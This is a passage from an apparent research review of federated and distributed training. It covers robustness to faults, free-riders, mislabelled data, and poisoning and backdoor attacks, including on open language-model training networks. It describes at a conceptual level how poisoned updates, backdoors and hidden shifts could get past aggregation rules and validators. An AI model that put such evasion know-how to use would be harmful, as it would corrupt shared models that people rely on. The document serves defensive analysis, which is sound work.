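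One missed round does little harm, but some clients miss far more rounds than others. *Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, gives the example of devices in remote areas, whose poor connections bias the model towards better-connected devices. Suppose 60% of phones are urban and complete 90% of their rounds, while 40% are rural and complete 45%. Rural phones then send only 25% of the updates. If the best value of some parameter is 0 for urban users and 1 for rural users, the best compromise is 0.40, but averaging the updates that arrive gives 0.25.

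Avent and colleagues list other causes of uneven participation. Phones usually train while charging, so night-shift workers may count for too much or too little. A server that keeps only the first results to arrive favours newer, faster phones, whose owners are probably wealthier. It also favours phones with little data, because they finish sooner.

Faulty data can reach the model even if every calculation is correct. If a clinic's labels are wrong, its training program computes an accurate gradient for the wrong answers. A hospital may clean its data before training, but this is unlikely on phones. A preprocessing bug, such as one that inverts pixels or runs words together, can affect every example.

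Silent data corruption occurs when a hardware fault produces a wrong result without an error message. If the fault is on a hospital's computer, the error enters that hospital's update. A fault on the server can change the global model directly, even after the server has applied the aggregation rule.

### Participants who save effort

Suppose the clinic wants the finished model but does not want to pay for computing time or image labelling. It could become what researchers call a free-rider and return the global model in every round without training it, perhaps adding a little random noise to make it look trained.

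A free-rider deliberately breaks the protocol and misleads the other participants, but it does not want to damage a model it hopes to use, so it lacks an attacker's usual goals. Dang and colleagues nevertheless list free-riders among internal adversaries. The server cannot see a participant's motive. A clinic with an old computer might cut its training short for lack of time and send much the same update as a clinic that stops early to save electricity.

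With plain averaging, an update of zero mostly slows the training. The clinic has a weight of 0.05, so each step would be 95% as long as the average of the other hospitals' updates. The greater loss is that the model would learn nothing from the clinic's data. If the university hospital sent an update of zero, the model would learn nothing from half of all the images.

A robust rule can give a free-rider more influence than averaging would. For example, four honest clients each raise a different parameter by 1 and leave the other three unchanged, while a fifth client sends only zeros. The squared distance between two honest updates is 2, but the squared distance from any honest update to the free-rider's is 1. If the server allows for one Byzantine client, Krum gives each honest update a score of 3 and the free-rider's a score of 2. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, which is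 the zeros, so the model does not change. The mean would have raised every parameter by 0.2. Honest updates that differ this much fall outside Krum's guarantee, but very uneven data could produce them.

All participants have the same reason to save effort, so free-riders may not remain a minority. Contracts, audits and rewards for measured contributions address this motive directly. But measuring contributions can be unfair to participants such as the specialist centre, because the rare disease in its data may be missing from the test images. Proofs that a client computed its update from its own data would expose an invented update, but not careless labelling.

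### The argument that worst-case defences cover accidents

Defenses from security research may already protect against many of these faults. Avent and colleagues write that techniques designed for worst-case attacks "are also able to effectively address non-malicious failures". A guarantee that holds whatever a minority of clients send covers numbers produced by a faulty memory chip as well as those sent by an intruder, so the designer does not have to predict every bug. For instance, when a software fault made the clinic return 40.60 instead of 0.60, the median would have kept the parameter within the range of the other hospitals' values.

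Avent and colleagues qualify this argument a page later. They describe distorted updates and noisy data as mild forms of poisoning, which defences against poisoning could in principle handle. But in 2019 they doubted that this was practical, because no training method had been shown to be robust in the federated setting and robust methods might need too much computation. They also suggested that plain averaging might already tolerate small amounts of noise.

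The argument is strongest for a large error at a single client and weaker when most clients share a fault, because the guarantee requires an honest majority. Suppose three of the four hospitals install the same faulty software, which inverts their images. For one parameter, they send −0.12, −0.10 and −0.09, while the unaffected hospital sends +0.10. The mean is −0.05 and the median is −0.095, so the robust rule removes most of the influence of the only correct update.

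Shared software makes simultaneous faults more likely. If each of four hospitals independently had a 10% chance of a fault in a given month, the chance that two or more would be faulty at once would be about 5%. If all four used the same software, and that software had a 10% chance of a fault, there would be a 10% chance that all four were faulty at once. No hospital's update would then stand out from the others. Tests on the hospitals' own images might also look normal, because the same software inverts the test images, but the model would fail for an outside doctor whose software works correctly.

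No aggregation rule can repair this by comparing updates. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that no rule meets their definition of robustness once half the clients are faulty. The server could receive exactly the same updates if the sound and faulty halves swapped roles, so it could not tell from the updates which half was faulty.

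Differences between honest clients are not confined to a minority, and they cause an error that remains in the bounds on robust aggregation. In the phone example, a median of the updates would move the parameter to 0, the best value for urban users. This is further from the compromise of 0.40 than the 0.25 given by the mean. The error comes from missing updates, since every update received is correct.

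### Experiments with plain averaging

Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023), in *Keep It Simple*, tested how well federated averaging works with unreliable clients in two rural applications. In the first, three sites trained a model to recognise weeds in pasture from infrared images. Site A had about 60,000 samples, site B 30,000 and site C 6,000, and site C had only one of the three weed species. With all three sites taking part, the federated model reached 96.3% accuracy after 10,000 rounds. Models that the sites trained alone reached 38% to 70%, and a model trained on the pooled data reached 98.9%.

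The researchers then made one site drop out at random. Accuracy fell by less than 15% when site A took part in only 25% of the rounds, and by less than 5% when site B or C dropped out. Failed uploads did less harm than failed downloads. A site that misses a download keeps training its own outdated model, so its next update starts from a different model than the other sites' updates do. Averaging works best when all updates start from the same model.

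In the second application, clients classified animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras around Wellington, New Zealand. Huang and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Clients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 15 with correct labels | about 0.90 |
| 8 with correct labels and 7 with mislabelled data | 0.86 |
| The 8 with correct labels alone | 0.88 |

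False labels at almost half the clients therefore reduced performance by 0.04. A perfect filter that removed those seven clients would have recovered only half of that loss, because the model would still have lacked their images. Correcting the labels could have recovered all of it.

A wrong setting at one client did far more damage. Six clients with correct data were supposed to use a learning rate (the step size in training) of 0.0001. When one client's rate was raised to as much as 0.004, the AUROC stayed at about 0.88. Above 0.004, it never rose above 0.5. A robust rule might well have helped here, because the faulty client was in the minority and its large updates would probably have stood out, but Huang and colleagues tested only federated averaging. A simple check of each client's settings before training might have been enough to prevent the failure.

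Huang and colleagues conclude that federated averaging "should be the algorithm of choice" for unreliable rural infrastructure and non-technical users. Their dropout results support this better than their learning-rate results, since non-technical users are likely to make configuration mistakes. They acknowledge that the low learning rate may also explain why false labels did so little harm. In a further test with six clients, one of which had false labels, raising that client's learning rate tenfold lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85.

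### When the mean does better than robust rules

Peng and colleagues compared the mean with robust aggregation rules. They call the problem label poisoning, but their definition requires no attacker. Under it, some clients have false labels and otherwise follow the training protocol exactly, as a hospital with careless radiologists would.

Such a client cannot send an arbitrary update. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, the gradient for one example is never longer than twice the length of the input, whatever the label. A false label can point the gradient in the wrong direction, but cannot make it enormous. Let $A$ be the greatest distance between a mislabelled client's gradient and the honest average $\bar g$. If a fraction $\delta$ of the clients have false labels and their average gradient is $\tilde g$, the plain mean misses the honest average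 by

$$\lVert (1-\delta)\bar g + \delta \tilde g - \bar g \rVert = \delta \lVert \tilde g - \bar g \rVert \le \delta A$$

With one mislabelled client in ten, the mean's error is at most $0.1A$. The error of a robust rule depends instead on $\xi$, the greatest distance between one honest client's gradient and the honest average. When honest clients differ so much that $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, Peng and colleagues prove that the mean's lasting error is the best possible up to a constant factor. Measured by the squared gradient, the lasting error is proportional to $\delta^2\xi^2$ for the mean and to $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ for the trimmed mean, where $\delta$ is the fraction of clients that are mislabelled. Constant factors aside, the two are similar when $\delta$ is small, but at 30% the trimmed mean's expression is about six times as large.

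Peng and colleagues had ten clients train a small neural network on the MNIST digits. One client had false labels, with 0 changed to 9, 1 to 8 and so on. They varied how many of its labels were false and how unevenly the digits were spread over the clients. FABA discards the updates furthest from the average, and LFighter groups similar gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned. The table shows percent accuracy.

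| Data across clients | False labels at one client | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | none | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Similar | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Uneven | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Uneven | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| Very uneven | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
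| Very uneven | 20% | 94.4 | 91.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 77.9 |
| Very uneven | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The choice of aggregation rule hardly mattered when clients had similar data. When the data were very uneven across clients, the trimmed mean was 14.5 percentage points less accurate than the plain mean, even though every label was correct. Falsifying 20% of one client's labels lowered the plain mean's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

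The paper's title is too general, however. When the data were uneven and all of one client's labels were false, LFighter was 11 points more accurate than the mean. With the same uneven data, FABA was also more accurate when all of the client's labels were false (94.3%) than when 60% were (90.0%), probably because a fully mislabelled client is easier to recognise. Radiologists' mistakes usually affect only some labels, which favours the mean, but a software error that swaps two diagnosis codes could affect all the images with those diagnoses.

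Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when client data differ strongly enough, or when the disturbance from false labels is comparable to the differences between honest gradients. They also found it generally best with two or three mislabelled clients out of ten, when all the images of each digit were at one client. The mean is still unsafe against a client that sends an extreme update, whether through malice or a wrong learning rate.

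### Silent errors in large training runs

The best evidence on real hardware faults comes from training large language models in data centres. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two reports from developers. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini.

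Many earlier studies simulated these faults, but Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Healthy machines gave exactly the same results for the same calculation, so any difference came from the fault. In a single training step, the error never exceeded 5.1% of the length of the true gradient. During pretraining, the loss stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted away from the correct ones.

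The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training data had been reordered. On one machine, however, the loss rose sharply near the end of training for one task, and the resulting model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's model. Two other machines had similar spikes earlier, but training recovered. Each faulty machine trained a whole model by itself, which makes the effects easier to see than in a run spread over thousands of machines.

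An error of 5% would not stand out among updates from hospitals with different patients. A robust rule would limit its effect in any one round, but would not identify which machine needs replacing. *TrainSDC* (2026) also reports that the largest immediate error is not necessarily the most harmful, because some errors fade while others bias later updates. A filter for large deviations could therefore miss the most harmful errors.

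The more direct remedy is to repeat the calculation. Ma and colleagues found that checksums (extra totals that should reveal a wrong matrix multiplication) did not detect the errors reliably. They suggest using a spare machine to repeat one other machine's work at each step and compare the gradients. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. It looks for signs of a harmful update and then recomputes only the latest step. This limited the damage in LLaMA models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Slow drift that leaves no clear sign would be harder to catch this way.

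A hospital could repeat a batch on a second machine of its own, but the other hospitals could not repeat it because they do not have the images.

### Remedies from outside security

Ordinary fault tolerance handles crashes. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a Google system in which the crash of one aggregator loses only the devices connected to it. If the main aggregator fails, the system restarts the round from the last saved result. To allow for missing clients, the server can also invite more phones than it needs. But if it then keeps only the first to finish, it favours fast phones and adds to the bias from uneven participation. Waiting longer avoids this but slows training. The server can also accept late updates in a later round, although Dang and colleagues warn that such asynchronous training introduces outdated updates and makes anomalies harder to trace.

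Another method, which Huang and colleagues review, replaces a missing update with one from a client whose earlier updates were similar. This could work for a regional hospital that resembles its neighbour, but not for the specialist centre, because no other client's updates are similar to its own.

Reweighting corrects some of the bias. In the phone example, the server could divide each update's weight by the probability that the phone reports, 0.9 for urban phones and 0.45 for rural ones. The rural share of the total weight would rise from 25% to the correct 40%, so the parameter would reach 0.40. Reweighting assumes that the rural phones that report resemble those that do not, and it cannot represent people without phones. It also conflicts with security, because an attacker with a rural phone would get twice the weight of one with an urban phone. For noisy labels, Huang and colleagues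 cite a method that estimates the noise at each client and accounts for it when combining the models.

Data validation can catch a fault before training begins. The four hospitals could each run an agreed test image through their own preprocessing software and compare the result with a known correct output. That would reveal inverted pixels even if all four had the same bug. They could also compare the share of images labelled as pneumonia with the share in previous months. Honest hospitals have good reason to run these checks, though a malicious one could skip them. For developers who cannot see the data, Avent and colleagues suggest jointly training a model that generates artificial examples, with differential privacy to protect the real ones. A bug that inverted the pixels might be visible in the artificial images.

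Monitoring can detect harm without identifying its cause. *FL-GUARD* (2024) proposes checking during training whether the shared model does better for each client than a model trained on that client's data alone. If it does no better for most clients, the cause could be uneven data, lost connections or an attack. Testing in every round would take a lot of extra work, so clients estimate the benefit from their training data. A hospital whose labels are wrong could get a misleading estimate, because it would judge both models against those labels.

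Some of these remedies require the server to see individual updates. *Federated Analytics* (2023), a survey of joint statistics on private data, notes that secure aggregation can make both malicious and non-malicious faults harder to detect. Each hospital can avoid this problem by running checks on its own data, and it can report a failed check without revealing any images or updates.

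## How realistic the assumed attackers are

Experiments on poisoned updates often give the attacker 20% or more of the clients. That share could be one hospital in a group of five, but in a large phone network it would be an enormous number of devices. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations. An attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they knew how such systems run, but their employer also had an interest in the paper's conclusions.

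### What it costs to attack a billion phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that only two kinds of untargeted attacker are practical. The first changes the data on a phone without breaking into the training software, and never sees the global model. They set a realistic limit of 0.1% of clients for this attacker. The second breaks into the software and can send any update. Because breaking in is harder, they set this limit at 0.01%. Both limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from a count of compromised phones.

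For Gboard, 0.01% of clients is 100,000 phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per phone, the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million, while 25% of clients would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker could instead rent access to already hacked phones or hide malicious code in a popular app. Either way, the attacker would have to evade antivirus software and keep up with changes to the training program. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach far more phones, but would probably control the server too.

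They then simulated attacks within these limits. The table shows percent accuracy with plain averaging. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from many people, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
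| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These numbers come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for poisoned updates. The CIFAR-10 result also cannot describe a fixed group of attackers, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, because the server selects so few clients per round that it usually misses the attackers. This is too optimistic for poisoned updates. In their simulation, a single selected attacker sends an update so large that the model stops learning. On FEMNIST, the server selected 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, so three attackers among 34,000 clients would have about an 89% chance of being in at least one round. The reported accuracy is the best the model reached in any round,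 so a small drop may mean only that the model had already learned well before an attacker was first selected. The operator could return to a saved version, but the attack would still have stopped training.

Larger rounds are also more likely to include a malicious client. The simulations used 25 or 50 clients per round, but Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems can use up to 5,000. If 0.01% of a billion phones are malicious, a round of 50 has a 0.5% chance of including at least one of them, and a round of 5,000 has a 39% chance.

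Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. When the server capped the length of every update, attacks within the practical limits reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point, about the same as with the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. Capping length takes far less computation than Multi-Krum. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with the cap and not at all with the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. Limiting how many examples each client may contribute also made poisoned data almost harmless.

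### Flawed tests of defences and attacks

Even if realistic attackers are weak, researchers could have good reason to test defences against strong ones, but many don't. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the experiments in 50 papers that propose defences. Almost 40% of the papers used only simple attacks, such as random noise or reversed updates, which earlier work had shown to be ineffective. Close to half gave all clients similar data, which is the easiest case for a defence.

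The choice of dataset can determine the result. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean against an attack designed for it, with 20% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7% on the MNIST digits, but from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. About 30% of the papers based most of their conclusions on MNIST alone.

Other choices make attacks look stronger than they are. About 40% of the papers used a slow form of training in which each client sends a single gradient per round. The model needs many more rounds to learn, so the attacker has more time to do damage. With federated averaging, training finishes sooner and the same attack usually does less harm.

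Khan and colleagues also re-tested FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model. It keeps the clients' old updates and uses them to estimate what honest clients would have sent, so that clients don't have to repeat all their training. On MNIST it raised a poisoned model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the 92% that honest clients alone could reach. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 the repaired models' accuracy remained 11 and 19 points below what honest clients could reach. FedRecover also relies on the server to identify the attackers. When the server missed half the malicious clients and wrongly excluded half the honest ones, repair raised accuracy on FEMNIST only from 57% to 59%.

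The researchers could not get the original code and wrote their own version, which might explain part of the shortfall, although that version reproduced the published results on the easier datasets. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a follow-up, expanded the list of common problems to six and re-tested three defences.

*BackFed* reports errors in the code of several published backdoor attacks. A3FL's code allowed pixel values outside the possible range, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. Neurotoxin trained and tested its backdoor on the same data. 3DFed's code contained a mistake that impaired the defence the attack was meant to evade. A later abstract of *BackFed* adds that most backdoor attacks need so much computation that a server could shut them out with a deadline, although this would also exclude honest people with slow phones.

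### Backdoors under less favourable conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They built a test framework, TFLlib, and simulated 100 clients, with the server choosing ten at random in each round. They used two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets, and made between 1% and 10% of the clients malicious. In the "ideal" setting, clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the "practical" setting, all three varied between clients.

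Most studies report how often a backdoor works after the final round. Chen and colleagues instead averaged its success over the last tenth of training and measured how much it varied. In the ideal setting, several attacks worked almost perfectly on many datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended on the data. Several backdoors still worked well on CIFAR-10 and both text datasets. On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, an attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger remained effective, but three others were much weaker. Adding malicious clients did not always help the attacker. On shopping records, one backdoor became highly effective at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's normal accuracy collapsed at the same share, which would probably reveal the attack.

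An unstable backdoor can still do harm, because users receive the model from a single round. If a backdoor works in half of the late rounds and the operator stops at an arbitrary one, the released model has an even chance of containing it.

The study is an unfinished preprint that tested no defences and omits its results for untargeted attacks as incomplete. The practical setting changes data, devices and connections together, so the comparison cannot show which of them weakened the backdoors. Chen and colleagues also rule out scaling up the malicious updates because it damages normal accuracy. Model replacement depends on scaling, which may partly explain why it did poorly on the tabular data. Although they call their attacker realistic, its share of 1% to 10% is 100 to 1,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for poisoned updates.

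### How often attackers are selected

Many earlier experiments placed a fixed number of attackers in every round, which is unlikely when clients are selected at random. The table assumes that the server picks ten different clients out of 100.

| Compromised clients | At least one in a round | Four or more in a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | impossible |
| 5 | 42% | 0.025% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.8% |
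| 69 | almost 100% | 99% |

An experiment with four attackers in every round of ten implies that someone has compromised most of the clients. Chen and colleagues say 71 clients must be compromised for a 99% chance of that many attackers in a round. The number should be 69, and their figure fits a calculation in which the server could pick the same client twice.

They also say that an attack lasting five rounds has a probability of only 0.001%, which is $0.1^5$. That is the chance that one particular client takes part in five particular rounds in a row. An attacker with several clients doesn't need the same one each time. With five compromised clients, the chance that each of five successive rounds includes at least one is

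$$0.416^5 \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2%. Training also offers many opportunities. In 500 rounds, the length of their text and tabular experiments, there is about a 98% chance that such a run of five occurs at some point.

The protection from random selection depends on how much an attacker can do in one round. Under plain averaging, an attacker can sometimes replace the model after being selected once. If the server limits the length of updates, the attacker must be selected many times, and honest clients can undo some of the damage between those rounds.

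### What the platforms offer

Chen and colleagues also list the features of 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities:

| Source | Platforms | List a privacy technique | List a poisoning-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 9 | 9 | 2 (IBM FL and Alibaba's FederatedScope) |
| Universities | 5 | 5 | 1 (Flower) |

The list classes six of the 14, including Flower, only as simulators. *Security Research Primitives and Attack Simulations in Flower*, a post on Flower's forum, proposes more tools for simulating attacks and evaluating defences, but describes them as support for research.

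Operators may have decided that the risk is too low to justify a robust rule, which would fit the estimates for phones. They may also dislike the available rules. All three platforms list Krum, but when Shejwalkar and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without any attack, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. The trimmed mean and the limit on update length did not reduce accuracy in the same test.

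The list probably understates the protection available. Twelve of the platforms offer differential privacy, which normally involves clipping. A server that clips whole updates is already using the simple defence that worked well against untargeted attacks, but a malicious client can skip clipping that is left to clients during local training. Zhang adds that companies may use defences they never publish, since they have little to gain from describing them. Operators may also be neglecting defences. The list can't be used to rule this out, because it shows only what the software offers, not what operators switch on or why.

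Shejwalkar and colleagues base their limits on costs and expert opinion, and Chen and colleagues rely on simulation. Records of attacks on running systems would be better evidence, but even good records would miss some attacks, because small losses of accuracy and unused backdoors can go unnoticed.

People have misused shared models in other ways, such as uploading malicious files to model hubs and using fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from Anthropic's models. Access was easy in both cases, and the reward was obvious in the second. Poisoning a keyboard app's training offers neither easy access nor an obvious reward, but attacking other collaborative projects might offer one or both.

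### Fake clients and small groups

The cost estimates assume that an attacker has to take over real phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts, and say that an operator facing millions of them should fix that before using federated learning. Fake accounts can be cheap. According to a news report they cite, Facebook closed 5.4 billion of them in 2019. If a server does not check that each client is a real device, one computer can pose as many clients. An attacker could then reach a 20% share of a research project with 10,000 volunteers by adding only 2,500 fake clients.

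Khan and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the phone estimates, accept that very large systems are expensive to poison. But they consider small and medium-sized projects vulnerable, partly because an attacker could tamper with the connections between clients and server instead of breaking into the clients. The cloud drive between Heidelberg and Utrecht is one such connection.

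If one of the four hospitals is compromised, the attacker controls 25% of the clients. All four take part in every round, so random selection offers no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider poisoned updates impractical between institutions. They argue that contracts bind the members, that professionals maintain their software, and that an attacker would have to stay inside an institution's systems for a long time and risk prosecution. They add that large data breaches are short-lived and steal information without changing the systems.

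They did not test this argument, and the point about time is weak if the server uses plain averaging, because an intruder at the clinic could then insert a backdoor in a single round. A staff member could also change labels without breaking in. Shejwalkar and colleagues did test poisoned data in collaborations between institutions and found no effect, but their test had 50 institutions, so each was only 2% of the group.

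The motive for such an attack is less clear. A criminal inside a hospital's network could make money more reliably by demanding a ransom for patient records than by corrupting a pneumonia model. A competing company or a resentful employee might have other motives. The probability of an attack is hard to estimate, but a limit on update length places almost no burden on four hospitals.

### Paid strangers on the internet

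Some developers now train large language models on strangers' computers, whose owners join over the internet and may receive payment. An attacker could then earn money by training honestly most of the time, instead of spending $25 on each phone. Even participants who don't care how the model behaves have a reason to cheat if they can collect the payment without doing the work.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave freely. Earlier projects of this kind had admitted only approved contributors. The model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar scale, which shows that open participation can produce a good model. It doesn't show that the system would withstand a determined attacker, because it may be that nobody tried to poison the model.

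How a project measures work affects how participants cheat. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) builds on an earlier network in which every participant trained a whole model and the winner took the entire reward, which encouraged participants to hoard good models instead of sharing them. IOTA divides one model among the participants, has validators continually measure each one's contribution, and pays them digital tokens in proportion to their work. This gives participants an incentive to produce whatever the validators measure, which may differ from useful training.

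Dividing the model among participants can also remove a comparison that defences rely on. In ordinary federated learning, every client sends an update for the same parameters, so the server can take a median. If only one participant holds a particular layer, the server has no second version to compare with, and a wrong result passes into the next layer. *Agora* (2026), a system for consumer graphics cards, also splits the model so that no participant holds all the weights. This makes the model harder to steal and makes it harder for a participant to search for inputs that fool it, but it also prevents honest participants from testing the complete model on their own machines.

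Measuring a contribution's value exactly is rarely feasible. The Shapley value, a standard method, averages how much a participant improves the result when added to each possible group of the others. Twenty participants can form about a million groups. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to approximate the value of training data by tracing gradients. It also lists rewarding genuine computation and penalising adversarial updates as requirements for future open networks.

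*MAGNET* (2026) has implemented several checks, including commit-reveal and slashing. In commit-reveal, participants submit a sealed version of their result and open it later, so that nobody can copy another's answer. Slashing takes away a deposit from participants who break the rules. The developers have tested the software's individual components, but not yet on a public network with participants who try to cheat.

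A simple calculation shows how large such a deposit might have to be. Suppose a batch of work pays 1 token and costs 0.8 tokens to compute, so honest work earns 0.2. Validators recompute 5% of batches at random, and anyone they catch loses the payment and a deposit $D$. A participant who sends invented results has no computing costs and can expect to earn

$$0.95 - 0.05D$$

Cheating stops being profitable when the deposit $D$ exceeds 15 tokens, or 15 times the payment for the batch. A deposit deters people who cheat for money, but someone who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to lose it. Different graphics cards also round numbers slightly differently, so validators would have to tolerate small discrepancies, and an attacker could hide small shifts within that tolerance.
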